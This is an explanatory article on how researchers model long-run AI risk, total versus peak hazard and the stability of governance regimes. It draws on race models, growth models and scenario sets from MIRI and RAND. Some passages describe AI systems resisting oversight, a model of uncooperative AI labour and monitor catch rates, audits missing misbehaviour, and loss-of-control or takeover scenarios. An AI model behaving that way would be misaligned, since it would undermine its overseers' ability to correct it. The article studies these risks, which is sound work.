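# Simulating long-run AI risk and lock-in under different governance regimes

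## What long-run simulations of AI risk try to show

Long-run simulations of AI risk are mathematical models, computer programs and structured games that trace how the danger from advanced AI could change over years, decades or longer. Researchers use them mainly to compare ways of governing the technology. For example, companies and states might race to build AI as capable as people, or governments might license the builders and inspect their work, or agree on an international halt. For each case, researchers ask how fast the danger grows, whether it falls again, and whether anybody could still correct a mistake.

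Researchers can't test by experiment how different governance regimes affect long-run AI risk and lock-in, because there is only one world. Instead, they write down assumptions about how AI development works and use a calculation or a group of human players to see where those assumptions lead. Economists, game theorists, risk analysts and AI safety researchers have all done this, but they use different terms, so we need to define those first.

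### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. A single system could, for example, draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment about as well as the people who do those jobs now. Definitions vary. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses AGI for capabilities comparable to human intelligence and "artificial superintelligence" for anything beyond. An unsigned simulation on the blog asentientai (2025) sets a higher bar, which includes improving itself and displacing human decision-makers in core domains, so by that definition people have already lost much of their control by the time AGI arrives.

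A *governance regime* is the set of rules on AI development in force at a given time, together with whoever makes and enforces them. One example is a set of safety promises that each company enforces on itself. Another would be a treaty with inspectors in the data centres.

The *catastrophe* is the irreversible bad event that a model counts. Many authors start from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanence matters a great deal in this definition. For example, Bostrom classifies a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as extremely horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

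Within that broad definition, modellers differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, assumed for the sake of analysis that a superintelligent AI with the power to dominate humanity causes a catastrophe only if it uses that power to do great harm. Other modellers count the loss of control itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "existential catastrophe" for several possible endpoints and "extinction risk" only for biological extinction. Kasirzadeh also distinguishes catastrophes by pace. One may strike in a single decisive event, or smaller disruptions may weaken institutions for years until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Comparing probabilities from different studies therefore means little until the reader has checked that they refer to the same kind of catastrophe.

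The *hazard* is the chance per month or year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, a world that has gone twenty years without the catastrophe still faces a 1 percent chance of it in the twenty-first. Such figures express degrees of belief, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Bostrom accepts this way of judging risk. He classes the first atomic test as an existential risk, given what people knew at the time, because there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, even though this turned out to be physically impossible.

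A *risk trajectory* is the hazard plotted against time. A hypothetical one might start at 0.1 percent a year, rise to 2 percent while the first AGI systems come into use, and fall to 0.3 percent once safety methods catch up. Some researchers instead plot their own index, such as the share of AI systems that resist oversight. The *horizon* is the length of time a simulation covers. The horizon for asentientai is 2025 to 2050, whereas *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) covers the entire future in which civilization could continue to exist. With a ten-year horizon, researchers could not distinguish Bostrom's ten-year Reich from an everlasting one.

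*Lock-in* is a state of the world that, once reached, lasts very long and that those inside it can hardly change. Railway gauges are a small, familiar example. Once a country's track, bridges and wagons all fit one width, the country keeps it whether or not its engineers still think it the best. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes this sort of lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination effects, sunk costs and organisational routines, sometimes after quite small accidents. Long-run AI models apply the idea to political orders, such as a government that uses AI to find and stop every challenger.

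### Where the models came from

*Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, credits Bostrom's 2002 paper with introducing the term. Bostrom's paper contains no simulation, but it gave later modellers a list of four endings. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into anything further. In a "shriek", some posthuman form of life arises, but within a very narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization drifts gradually and irrevocably away from the things people value. Only the bang resembles an accident that happens at a particular moment. The other three involve conditions that persist, so a model has to include time to represent them.

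*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Future of Humanity Institute report, 2013; *AI and Society*, 2016) presented the first well-known formal model of an AI race, which did not include time. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The output is a single probability of disaster for the whole race. Governance enters the paper only through its recommendations. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested mergers, joint projects and trust-building because fewer teams and less enmity lowered the probability of disaster in most of the cases they worked through.

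Barrett and Baum came from risk analysis and adopted the fault tree, which engineers use for nuclear power plants. The catastrophe is at the top of the tree, and the events and conditions that could combine to cause it branch out below, joined by AND and OR. The catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold, including failed containment of the AI and failed human attempts to make its goals safe. Influence diagrams show where an intervention, such as a review board for risky research, could prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought the values were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. They also could not settle the logic in two places. Nobody knew whether safety measures taken before an AI begins to improve itself would be enough without further measures during the process, so they labelled the junction "AND/OR?".

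Baum, Armstrong and colleagues gave the idea of a trajectory its general treatment in a paper that grew out of a 2017 workshop discussion led by Baum. They defined a trajectory as a time series of some attribute of human civilization and sorted the possibilities into four classes: a continuing status quo, catastrophe, radical technological transformation, and expansion into space. They deliberately left the vertical axis of their curves unlabeled, because one could measure a civilization by its population, its economic output or the quality of its members' lives, and which of these matters is partly an ethical question.

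By 2019, separate papers had described possible outcomes, races, causal pathways and curves. Quantifying a hazard that changes over time, under rules that may also change, required other techniques.

### Kinds of model

Differential equations describe how fast each quantity changes, given the present values of all the others. System dynamics uses them to follow stocks and flows with feedback between them, much as the water level in a bath depends on the tap and the drain. A recent example is *dynamical models of ai governability*, a post from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. It divides the AI labour that builds new AI into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. It then assumes rates for how well each pool reproduces itself, how often cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and how much misbehaviour the monitors catch. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative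 share settles at about 25 percent. Models of this kind are good for studying feedback and recovery after a shock. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), for instance, a simulated society under moderate governance recovers from disturbances, an ungoverned one returns to a poor state, and an over-governed one is especially fragile when the shock hits governance itself. Because the equations don't represent anyone making choices, they cannot show why a government would choose one set of rules over another.

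Game theory models how players choose. The modeller specifies the players, their options, what each wants and what each knows, and then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues used the number of teams, their enmity, their information and the importance of skill relative to risk-taking to calculate a level of safety and a chance of disaster. Such models usually leave out the path to equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues noted that one could model a dynamic process "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". Without one, the result doesn't indicate whether the slide into danger takes two years or twenty.

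A Markov chain divides the world into a few states and gives the probability of moving from each state to each other one in a single step. Here is a toy version with invented numbers and a step of one year:

| State this year | Race next year | Regulation next year | Catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Regulation | 5% | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

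A world that starts in a race has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe after one year. After two years the chance is 3.8 percent, and the chance that the world is under regulation has risen to about 18 percent. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the general rule that if $\alpha$ is the row of starting probabilities and $P$ the table, the probabilities after $t$ steps are $\alpha P^t$. The bottom row of the table makes catastrophe an *absorbing state*, which the model can enter but never leave, and the modeller can also compute the average time to reach it. A simple chain has no memory, so a world where a treaty has collapsed has the same prospects as one that never tried a treaty, unless the modeller adds a separate state for it. The results also depend heavily on how the modeller defines the states. In the asentientai simulation,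 a single state called "Collapse/Convergence" covers both systemic failure and the fusion of humans with machines, so counting the runs that end there does not give the number of catastrophes.

Planning models come from economics. They assume a single decision-maker, a regulator or "social planner", who can set the rules for everyone and wants the best result for society. The economist specifies the benefits of faster AI, the hazard that comes with it and the weight the planner gives to the future, then solves for the best policy, such as holding development at a certain pace until safety research has passed a certain point. The answer is sensitive to the weight given to the future, because a planner who cares little about people in 2100 will accept more danger in return for growth now. The solution also gives no reason to think that a real government would adopt the policy, or could make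 rivals abroad obey it.

Researchers can run these models with Monte Carlo sampling. They supply a range instead of a single value for each uncertain number, and the computer runs the model many times, drawing a new value from every range each time. EleutherAI's main chart shows the results as bands, each of which holds 85 percent of the sampled trajectories in its group. If 30 percent of the runs end badly, that figure depends on which combinations of values the modeller thought plausible and how the modeller weighted them, so it should not be read as the odds of a bad outcome. Sampling cannot correct a wrong range, and it does not change the model's equations.

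The last type of simulation is a game played by people. The organisers hand out roles, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, along with a starting scenario and some rules, and the players negotiate, bluff and decide. This gives the organisers a record of decisions and the reasons for them, sometimes including moves that nobody would have thought to write into an equation. They can seldom repeat a game often enough to estimate probabilities. The players also don't suffer the consequences of a catastrophe in the game, and it is hard to know how much that changes the way they play.

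### Forecasts and conditional statements

A forecast is a claim about the actual world, such as "there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050". A conditional statement has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows", and it can be correct even if the assumptions are false.

Baum and colleagues drew a pair of curves to show how a delay can affect a civilization's long-run size. They compare two civilizations that grow exponentially, one of which begins its technological transformation later. The later one ends up just as large if growth continues until it reaches a fixed maximum size, but stays smaller permanently if growth stops at a fixed date. Estimating the long-run loss from a ten-year halt to AI development requires deciding which case describes our own future, and the curves don't show that.

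A conditional result can mislead in two ways. The conclusion may not follow from the assumptions because of an error in the algebra or code, which other researchers can check for. Or the assumptions may not fit the world, which is much harder to check and is the source of most of the disagreement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that the relative paths of capability growth and safety research remain uncertain, so governance cannot rest on probabilistic risk assessment alone. Both paths are natural inputs to a long-run model, but because they are uncertain, a modeller who needs them has to assume them.

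Most authors therefore claim only to show what would happen if their assumptions held. The asentientai post describes its model as "a foresight tool and not a predictive forecast", and the Brussels think tank CFG calls its scenarios for advanced AI "not predictive". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues for simulation because it lets policymakers treat a rule as a hypothesis and look for unintended consequences before the rule takes effect.

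Simulation results sometimes look more certain than their disclaimers suggest. The asentientai simulation puts the likelihood of AGI by 2050 at 95.3 percent with rapid progress and fragmented governance, and at 59.8 percent with slow progress and strong global regulation. Although reported to a decimal place, these figures follow from transition probabilities that the author chose and justified with historical trends or expert judgment, so they are very weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Each scenario also keeps the strength of governance fixed for all twenty-five years, so the simulation cannot show whether a regime would survive a crisis.

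EleutherAI's post warns that its model does not pick out a likely trajectory, but it also draws testable predictions from the model and reports support for one. Documents that the AI company Anthropic publishes about its models show that newer auditing tools, when applied to an AI model that had already been audited, turn up more misbehaviour than the older tools did. This finding bears on how much misbehaviour audits currently miss, but it would hold equally whether the uncooperative share ends up at 2 percent or 25 percent.

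## Peak risk, final risk and total risk

To compare two governance regimes, a researcher usually reduces each regime's risk curve to a single number. *Peak risk* is the highest value the curve reaches. *Final risk* is its value at the end of the simulated period. *Total risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens during that period. All three are reasonable measures, but they can rank the same two regimes differently.

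Peak and final risk are visible on the curve, while total risk takes a short calculation. Add up the hazard over the whole period to get the accumulated hazard, $H$. The total risk is then

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. $H$ is then 0.12 and the total risk is about 11 percent. The total is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the world got through the earlier ones. The gap grows over longer periods. Over five years at the same hazard, $H$ is 0.6 and the total risk is 45 percent, compared with 60 percent from adding up the monthly risks.

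In an invented example, companies race under regime A, and the hazard is 4 percent a year for five years. Safety methods then catch up, and the hazard drops permanently to 0.1 percent a year. Under regime B, an international agency keeps development very slow, and the hazard stays at 1 percent a year.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak risk | 4% a year | 1% a year |
| Final risk, at year 10 or year 50 | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
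| Accumulated hazard after 10 years | 0.205 | 0.10 |
| Total risk after 10 years | 18.5% | 9.5% |
| Accumulated hazard after 50 years | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Total risk after 50 years | 22% | 39% |

Regime B has the lower peak risk and regime A the lower final risk. Total risk is lower under B until about year 22, when $0.2 + 0.001(t-5) = 0.01t$, and lower under A after that. Two researchers who agree on every assumption about the world would therefore recommend opposite regimes if one ran the simulation for twenty years and the other for twenty-five.

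Total risk also doesn't reflect when a catastrophe happens. Most of A's risk comes in the first five years, whereas B's is spread evenly, so the expected number of years without a catastrophe is higher under B until about year 42.

On its own, peak risk is the least useful of the three measures because it leaves out how long the peak lasts. A hazard of 4 percent a year that lasts one week adds far less total risk than a hazard of 1 percent a year that lasts a decade.

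### What published studies report

Modellers often report only one of these measures. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives total risk for a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies face a total risk of 75 percent, an input Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a rule makes each company put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, total risk is 53.6 percent. If the rule instead sets the pace of capability research for all three, it is 4.1 percent.

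Peak risk can be partly recovered from Gan's calibration, which puts three quarters of the racing hazard into the last three months of an eighteen-month takeoff. The hazard in those months therefore averages about 35 percent a month, some fifteen times the average for the months before. Final risk is harder to recover, because Gan counts hazard only during the takeoff and assumes the danger ends with it. If some hazard remained afterwards, all three totals would approach 100 percent as the horizon got longer, and the large gap between the regimes would shrink.

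Other researchers plot an index, such as the share of uncooperative AI labour in EleutherAI's model. An index can show when risk is highest under a regime and whether it falls later. It can also rank regimes by peak or final value, if a higher index always means more danger. It can't give total risk, because nobody knows what yearly hazard corresponds to, for example, an uncooperative share of 25 percent.

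Adding up the index over time doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the index is 0.8 for five years and 0.1 for the next forty-five under one regime, and 0.2 for all fifty years under another. The first regime is safer over the fifty years if the hazard is proportional to the index (a total of 8.5 against 10), but the second is safer if the hazard is proportional to the square of the index (2 against 3.65). The area under the index curve can't be read as a risk until someone specifies how the hazard depends on the index.

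### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing AI development would lower total risk depends partly on where the hazard comes from. Gan uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* is the danger of having AI of a given capability in the world, and it builds up with every month spent at that level. Nuclear arsenals pose this kind of hazard, since every year brings another chance of war. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. The first atomic test posed this kind of hazard. Step hazard builds up with each advance, however long the advance takes.

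Suppose developers have ten steps left to take. Each step adds 0.005 to the accumulated hazard, and so does each month. At one step a month, the steps and the months each contribute 0.05, for a total risk of 9.5 percent. At one step every two months, the steps still contribute 0.05, but the twenty months contribute 0.10, and total risk rises to 13.9 percent. Peak risk falls, however, because the average monthly hazard drops from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

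So slowing down by itself adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, and the case for it depends on how people use the extra time. In this example, the slower path is safer if ten more months of safety research cut both kinds of hazard by more than a third. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but systems already in use keep adding state hazard. The equal split of racing hazard between the two kinds in Gan's calibration is also an assumption.

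### The time of perils

Regime A ended with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which is low in any one year but adds up to a large risk if it persists. The Stern Review on the economics of climate change used the same figure for the yearly chance of human extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that at this constant rate humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

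Any constant hazard has this effect sooner or later. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore seeks existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that this requires yearly risk either to keep trending downwards or to be extremely low and roughly stable. If the risk is falling, it also has to fall fast enough. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on. The accumulated hazard still grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in the end, but with these numbers it is so unimaginably far off that the certainty is of no practical interest.

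Ord thinks that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the *time of perils*, a dangerous stretch between long periods of relative safety. The evidence for the safe past is fairly good. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) quotes Ord's argument that natural risk can't be as high as 1 percent a century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. At that rate, the chance of surviving so long would have been about two in a billion. Ord puts the risk over the coming century at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity.

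The safe future is harder to argue for. Ord argues that humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, but that wisdom can catch up. He treats humanity as a collective agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stayed much as they are. A more mature civilization would take existential risks seriously and reduce them.

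In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that risk will fall. People who think risk is high now usually blame new technology, which has given humanity new means of destroying itself. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so that reasoning alone suggests risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a further argument.

The fall in risk would also have to be very large and come soon. Thorstad supposes that the risk is 20 percent a century during a perilous period and much lower afterwards, and asks what cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life. If the risk drops only to 1 percent, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century,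 however safe the world becomes afterwards, because humanity is so unlikely to survive that long.

Thorstad doesn't see how Ord's virtues could reduce risk two-thousandfold, from 20 percent to 0.01 percent. If countries achieved unity by merging into a single actor, the constituency of a country with 5 percent of the world's population would grow twentyfold, and its stake in survival would grow by at most that much. For India or China, each with more than 15 percent, the factor would be below seven. As for patience, voters might well remove a government that was much more patient than they were.

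These objections show only that the case for a fall in risk is weak, so risk could still fall. Thorstad also leaves aside the possibility that matters most here, that advanced AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the other risks. He says in a footnote that the question is too hard to settle in the paper.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as mainly a one-time risk. The AI may kill everyone, but if people survive the transition, the danger may not return every year as the danger of nuclear war does. A well-meaning system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might then suppress the remaining risks. The post puts the chance that something, whether AI or not, will secure humanity's long-term survival at perhaps 5 or 10 percent, and describes this estimate as subjective.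 A permanent order might keep final risk low and still be terrible to live under.

Another reply is that the hazard is uncertain. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that the Stern figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent a year are equally likely to be the true, constant hazard, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent, compared with one in 22,000 if the higher figure is certain. This is a good argument against extreme pessimism about survival, but it gives no reason to expect the world to become safer. The estimated hazard falls over time only because each year of survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along, so a downward-sloping risk trajectory does not by itself show that safety is improving.

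In a forum exchange, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can, under many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable again. He presents his objection as one of several arguments that each lower the estimated value by a few orders of magnitude. The dispute over value therefore depends on quite small probabilities, but a forecast that final risk will fall needs much stronger support.

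### How faster growth could lower total risk

Thorstad thinks the best support comes from economics. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) proposed that existential risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer, and that faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival. He later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell.

In a version from December 2024 under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with state hazard alone. Let $\delta(A)$ be the hazard at technology level $A$, and $\dot{A}$ the speed at which technology advances. The accumulated hazard is

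$$H = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA.$$

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology, so it halves the hazard accumulated there. If $H$ is finite, moving faster through the same levels lowers total risk. If $H$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up doesn't change that. Stopping permanently also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because the world then stays at a positive hazard forever.

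But why should $H$ be finite? Here Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, who chooses what fraction $x$ of possible consumption people get to enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta},$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall scale. Better technology raises the hazard and a lower $x$ reduces it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard climbs. As they grow richer, another unit of consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety. The result is an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the rise and fall in pollution that some economists expect as countries develop.

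Long-run survival is possible in the model only if two conditions hold. First, a society must be able to lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety ($\beta > \alpha$). Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as consumption grows. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number called $\gamma$, which must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

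The simulation starts in 1949. Its parameters are chosen so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, matching Stern, and begins to fall around 2049, when it is a little under 0.2 percent. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. If technology leaps forward by ten years, the hazard immediately rises by about a fifth, but the world skips ten years of danger, so the probability of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

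That gain takes about a century to appear. On the same figures, the leap raises total risk over the next ten years from about 1.1 to 1.3 percent. It lowers total risk only once the hazard without the leap would have fallen back to roughly today's level, which takes that long because the model's hazard declines slowly after its peak. Someone who simulated the same world for only fifty years would therefore conclude that faster growth is dangerous.

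In this example the peak comes sooner but is no higher. Faster growth does raise the peak when progress adds danger directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard at each technology level proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$. A $\zeta$ of 0 gives pure state hazard, and a $\zeta$ of 1 gives pure step hazard, which they call transition risk. If $\zeta$ is 0.5 and policy doesn't change, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the hazard at every level, including the peak, by 1.41. The time spent at each level halves, so the accumulated hazard still falls by 29 percent. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard at every level and doubles the accumulated hazard.

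The outcome then depends on whether $\zeta$ is above or below 1, which nobody has measured for AI. Optimal policy relaxes the limit to $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$, but only after the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety. In the simulation, those sacrifices don't begin until around 2049, so the stricter limit applies today. The relaxed limit also relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than ones that every laboratory has to buy separately, such as protective equipment.

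Under pure state hazard, a higher peak strengthens the case for speeding through it, because leaving a more dangerous stretch quickly avoids more risk. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected, however, that speeding through no longer helps if the peak is high enough. The commenter is right if speed adds enough danger of its own ($\zeta$ above 1), or if nothing guarantees that the hazard falls after the peak.

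Thorstad gives several reasons for doubting that risk will come down. The 2019 model made consumption the source of risk, whereas most people who worry about AI or engineered pandemics worry about technology. *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* replies that ideas in research papers do no damage until somebody uses them, so production may be the right variable after all. The 2024 model largely avoids the problem by letting the hazard depend directly on technology. Thorstad adds that safety research can backfire. For example, a system built to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and in such cases spending more on safety doesn't increase safety.

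His most serious objection is that real governments are nothing like the planner. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each would rather leave the cost to the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one way AI could cause such a failure. If a powerful AI's values are locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, the safety spending may never come. The paper's scenarios therefore include hazards that keep rising with consumption, and a hazard that never falls makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

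In the abstract of the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The 2024 version gives little support to readers who have taken this as an argument against caution, such as the business newsletter 2PM, whose *Strategy* (2026) concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Much of the benefit of growth in the 2024 model comes from bringing about severe regulation sooner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

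The result also covers only an acceleration that speeds up everything relevant to risk equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as $(1+t)^{-2}$ as safety improves, however fast technology advances. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the accumulated hazard is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the chance is zero. A race in AI capabilities could easily fit this pattern, since hiring more engineers and buying more chips does little to speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

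## How models represent governance regimes and measure their stability

Regimes A and B in the last section were only hazard curves. To derive such a curve from a political arrangement, a modeller has to decide which numbers the arrangement changes and what could end it. Written scenarios can supply the arrangement, but two sets from 2025 leave much for the modeller to decide.

### Two sets of regimes

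*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Under *off switch and halt*, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and later use them to enforce a moratorium that may last decades. Under a *US national project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. Under *light touch*, development is left to private companies, much as it is today. Under *threat of sabotage*, the great powers hold AI back by threatening to sabotage any rival project that advances too far.

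Barnett and Scher rate each regime on four dangers. One is "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

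A simulation needs numbers in place of these words, but some comparisons don't depend on which numbers are chosen. The off switch and halt regime is rated at least as well as every other regime in every column, so it comes out safest under any scoring that gives worse ratings higher scores.

The comparison between light touch and the national project depends on the scoring. If a modeller scores Low, Mid and High as $L$, $M$ and $H$ and adds the four columns with equal weight, the national project gets $3H + L$ and light touch gets $2H + 2M$. The national project is then worse only if $H + L > 2M$. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the two tie at 10. With scores of 1, 10 and 100, the national project looks clearly worse, at 301 against 220. With scores of 1, 3 and 4, it looks slightly better, at 13 against 14.

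The ratings also assume that the world reaches the regime being rated. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but that difficulty doesn't affect its four ratings. If a government attempts a halt and fails, the result is one of the other listed regimes, and a model has to include some probability of that outcome.

The other set comes from RAND, an American research organisation. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They picked eight scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and sorted them by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it.

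| Result | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| AGI weakens both | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The columns of this table describe something like a regime, while the rows are results. In "The New '90s", for example, the US government controls AGI development directly, rivals fall more than a year behind, and American developers make AGI safe. A modeller who enters this scenario as an input has already assumed that the policy works. A simulation could instead start from the degree of centralization, add assumptions about technology and rivalry, and compute which row follows.

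Even the degree of centralization isn't entirely up to governments. Pavel and colleagues point out that if training becomes cheaper, more actors can build powerful AI and a single leader has more trouble staying ahead. Suppose training an AGI costs $8 billion, the cost halves every year, and the rules stay the same. After six years, training costs $125 million, which many more companies and states can afford.

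The two sets also differ in how they depict a halt to AI development. In Barnett and Scher's version, countries monitor and enforce the halt together. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure, and the shock leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue development at a slower pace. Verification is patchy, so each side looks for signs of cheating, such as an unexplained scientific breakthrough. A model that records only whether a treaty is in force would treat these two scenarios as the same.

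### Regimes as fixed parameters

The simplest way to code a regime is as a set of numbers that stay the same for the whole run. A light-touch regime might have many developers, a fast pace and little spending on safety, while a halt would have a pace close to zero. Compliance can also be one of the numbers. If the hazard is 0.2 percent a year under an agreement that everyone obeys and 2 percent in an open race, a modeller might assume that 80 percent compliance gives a hazard of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.56$ percent, nearly three times the hazard under full compliance. The relationship may not be linear, though, because one secret project might be as dangerous as several open ones.

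The asentientai simulation keeps one governance regime in place throughout each run. This makes runs easy to compare, because any difference between them must come from their settings, but it also means that no regime can end before the simulation's time horizon.

Barnett and Scher don't expect all the regimes they describe to last. They know of no credible story in which light touch is stable in the long run, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough for military and economic power. They also doubt that a halt in the United States alone would hold, since other countries would eventually catch up. A simulation that runs light touch for a century with fixed settings therefore represents a regime that Barnett and Scher don't expect to last that long.

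### Regimes that can end

A Markov chain can represent switches between regimes. In a model with two regimes, *agreement* and *racing*, an agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts $1/0.05 = 20$ years on average. This average is slightly misleading because a few very long-lived agreements pull it up. The chance that an agreement is still in force is just under half after 14 years and $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 percent, after 50 years.

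Now suppose that racing turns into agreement with a probability of 10 percent a year. In the long run, the flow out of agreement has to equal the flow into it. If agreement holds for a share $s$ of the time, then

$$0.05\,s = 0.10\,(1 - s),$$

so $s$ is two thirds. With a hazard of 0.2 percent a year under agreement and 2 percent while racing, the average hazard is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 = 0.8$ percent a year. Over a century that adds up to a total risk of about 55 percent.

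| World | Average hazard per year | Total risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent agreement | 0.2% | 18% |
| Permanent racing | 2% | 87% |
| Switching between the two | 0.8% | 55% |
| Switching, with the collapse rate halved to 2.5% | 0.56% | 43% |
| Switching, with no hazard at all under agreement | 0.67% | 49% |

The last two rows show that halving the chance that the agreement collapses lowers total risk more than making it perfectly safe while it lasts. Most of the danger in this example comes from the years of racing between agreements, which better safety rules inside the agreement don't affect. Doubling the chance that a race ends in agreement, from 10 to 20 percent a year, would help exactly as much as halving the chance of collapse, because the share of time under agreement depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

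"Stability" can therefore mean that an agreement rarely collapses, or that a new one soon replaces it. The two are interchangeable when calculating the average hazard, but not when calculating the risk for a world with a given starting point. If the annual probabilities of collapse and replacement are 1 and 2 percent instead of 5 and 10, agreement still holds two thirds of the time and the average hazard is still 0.8 percent. But each regime lasts for generations, so the starting regime matters much more. Calculated year by year, the total risk over the century is about 40 percent for a world that begins under agreement and 65 percent for one that begins with a race, compared with 52 and 57 percent under the original probabilities.

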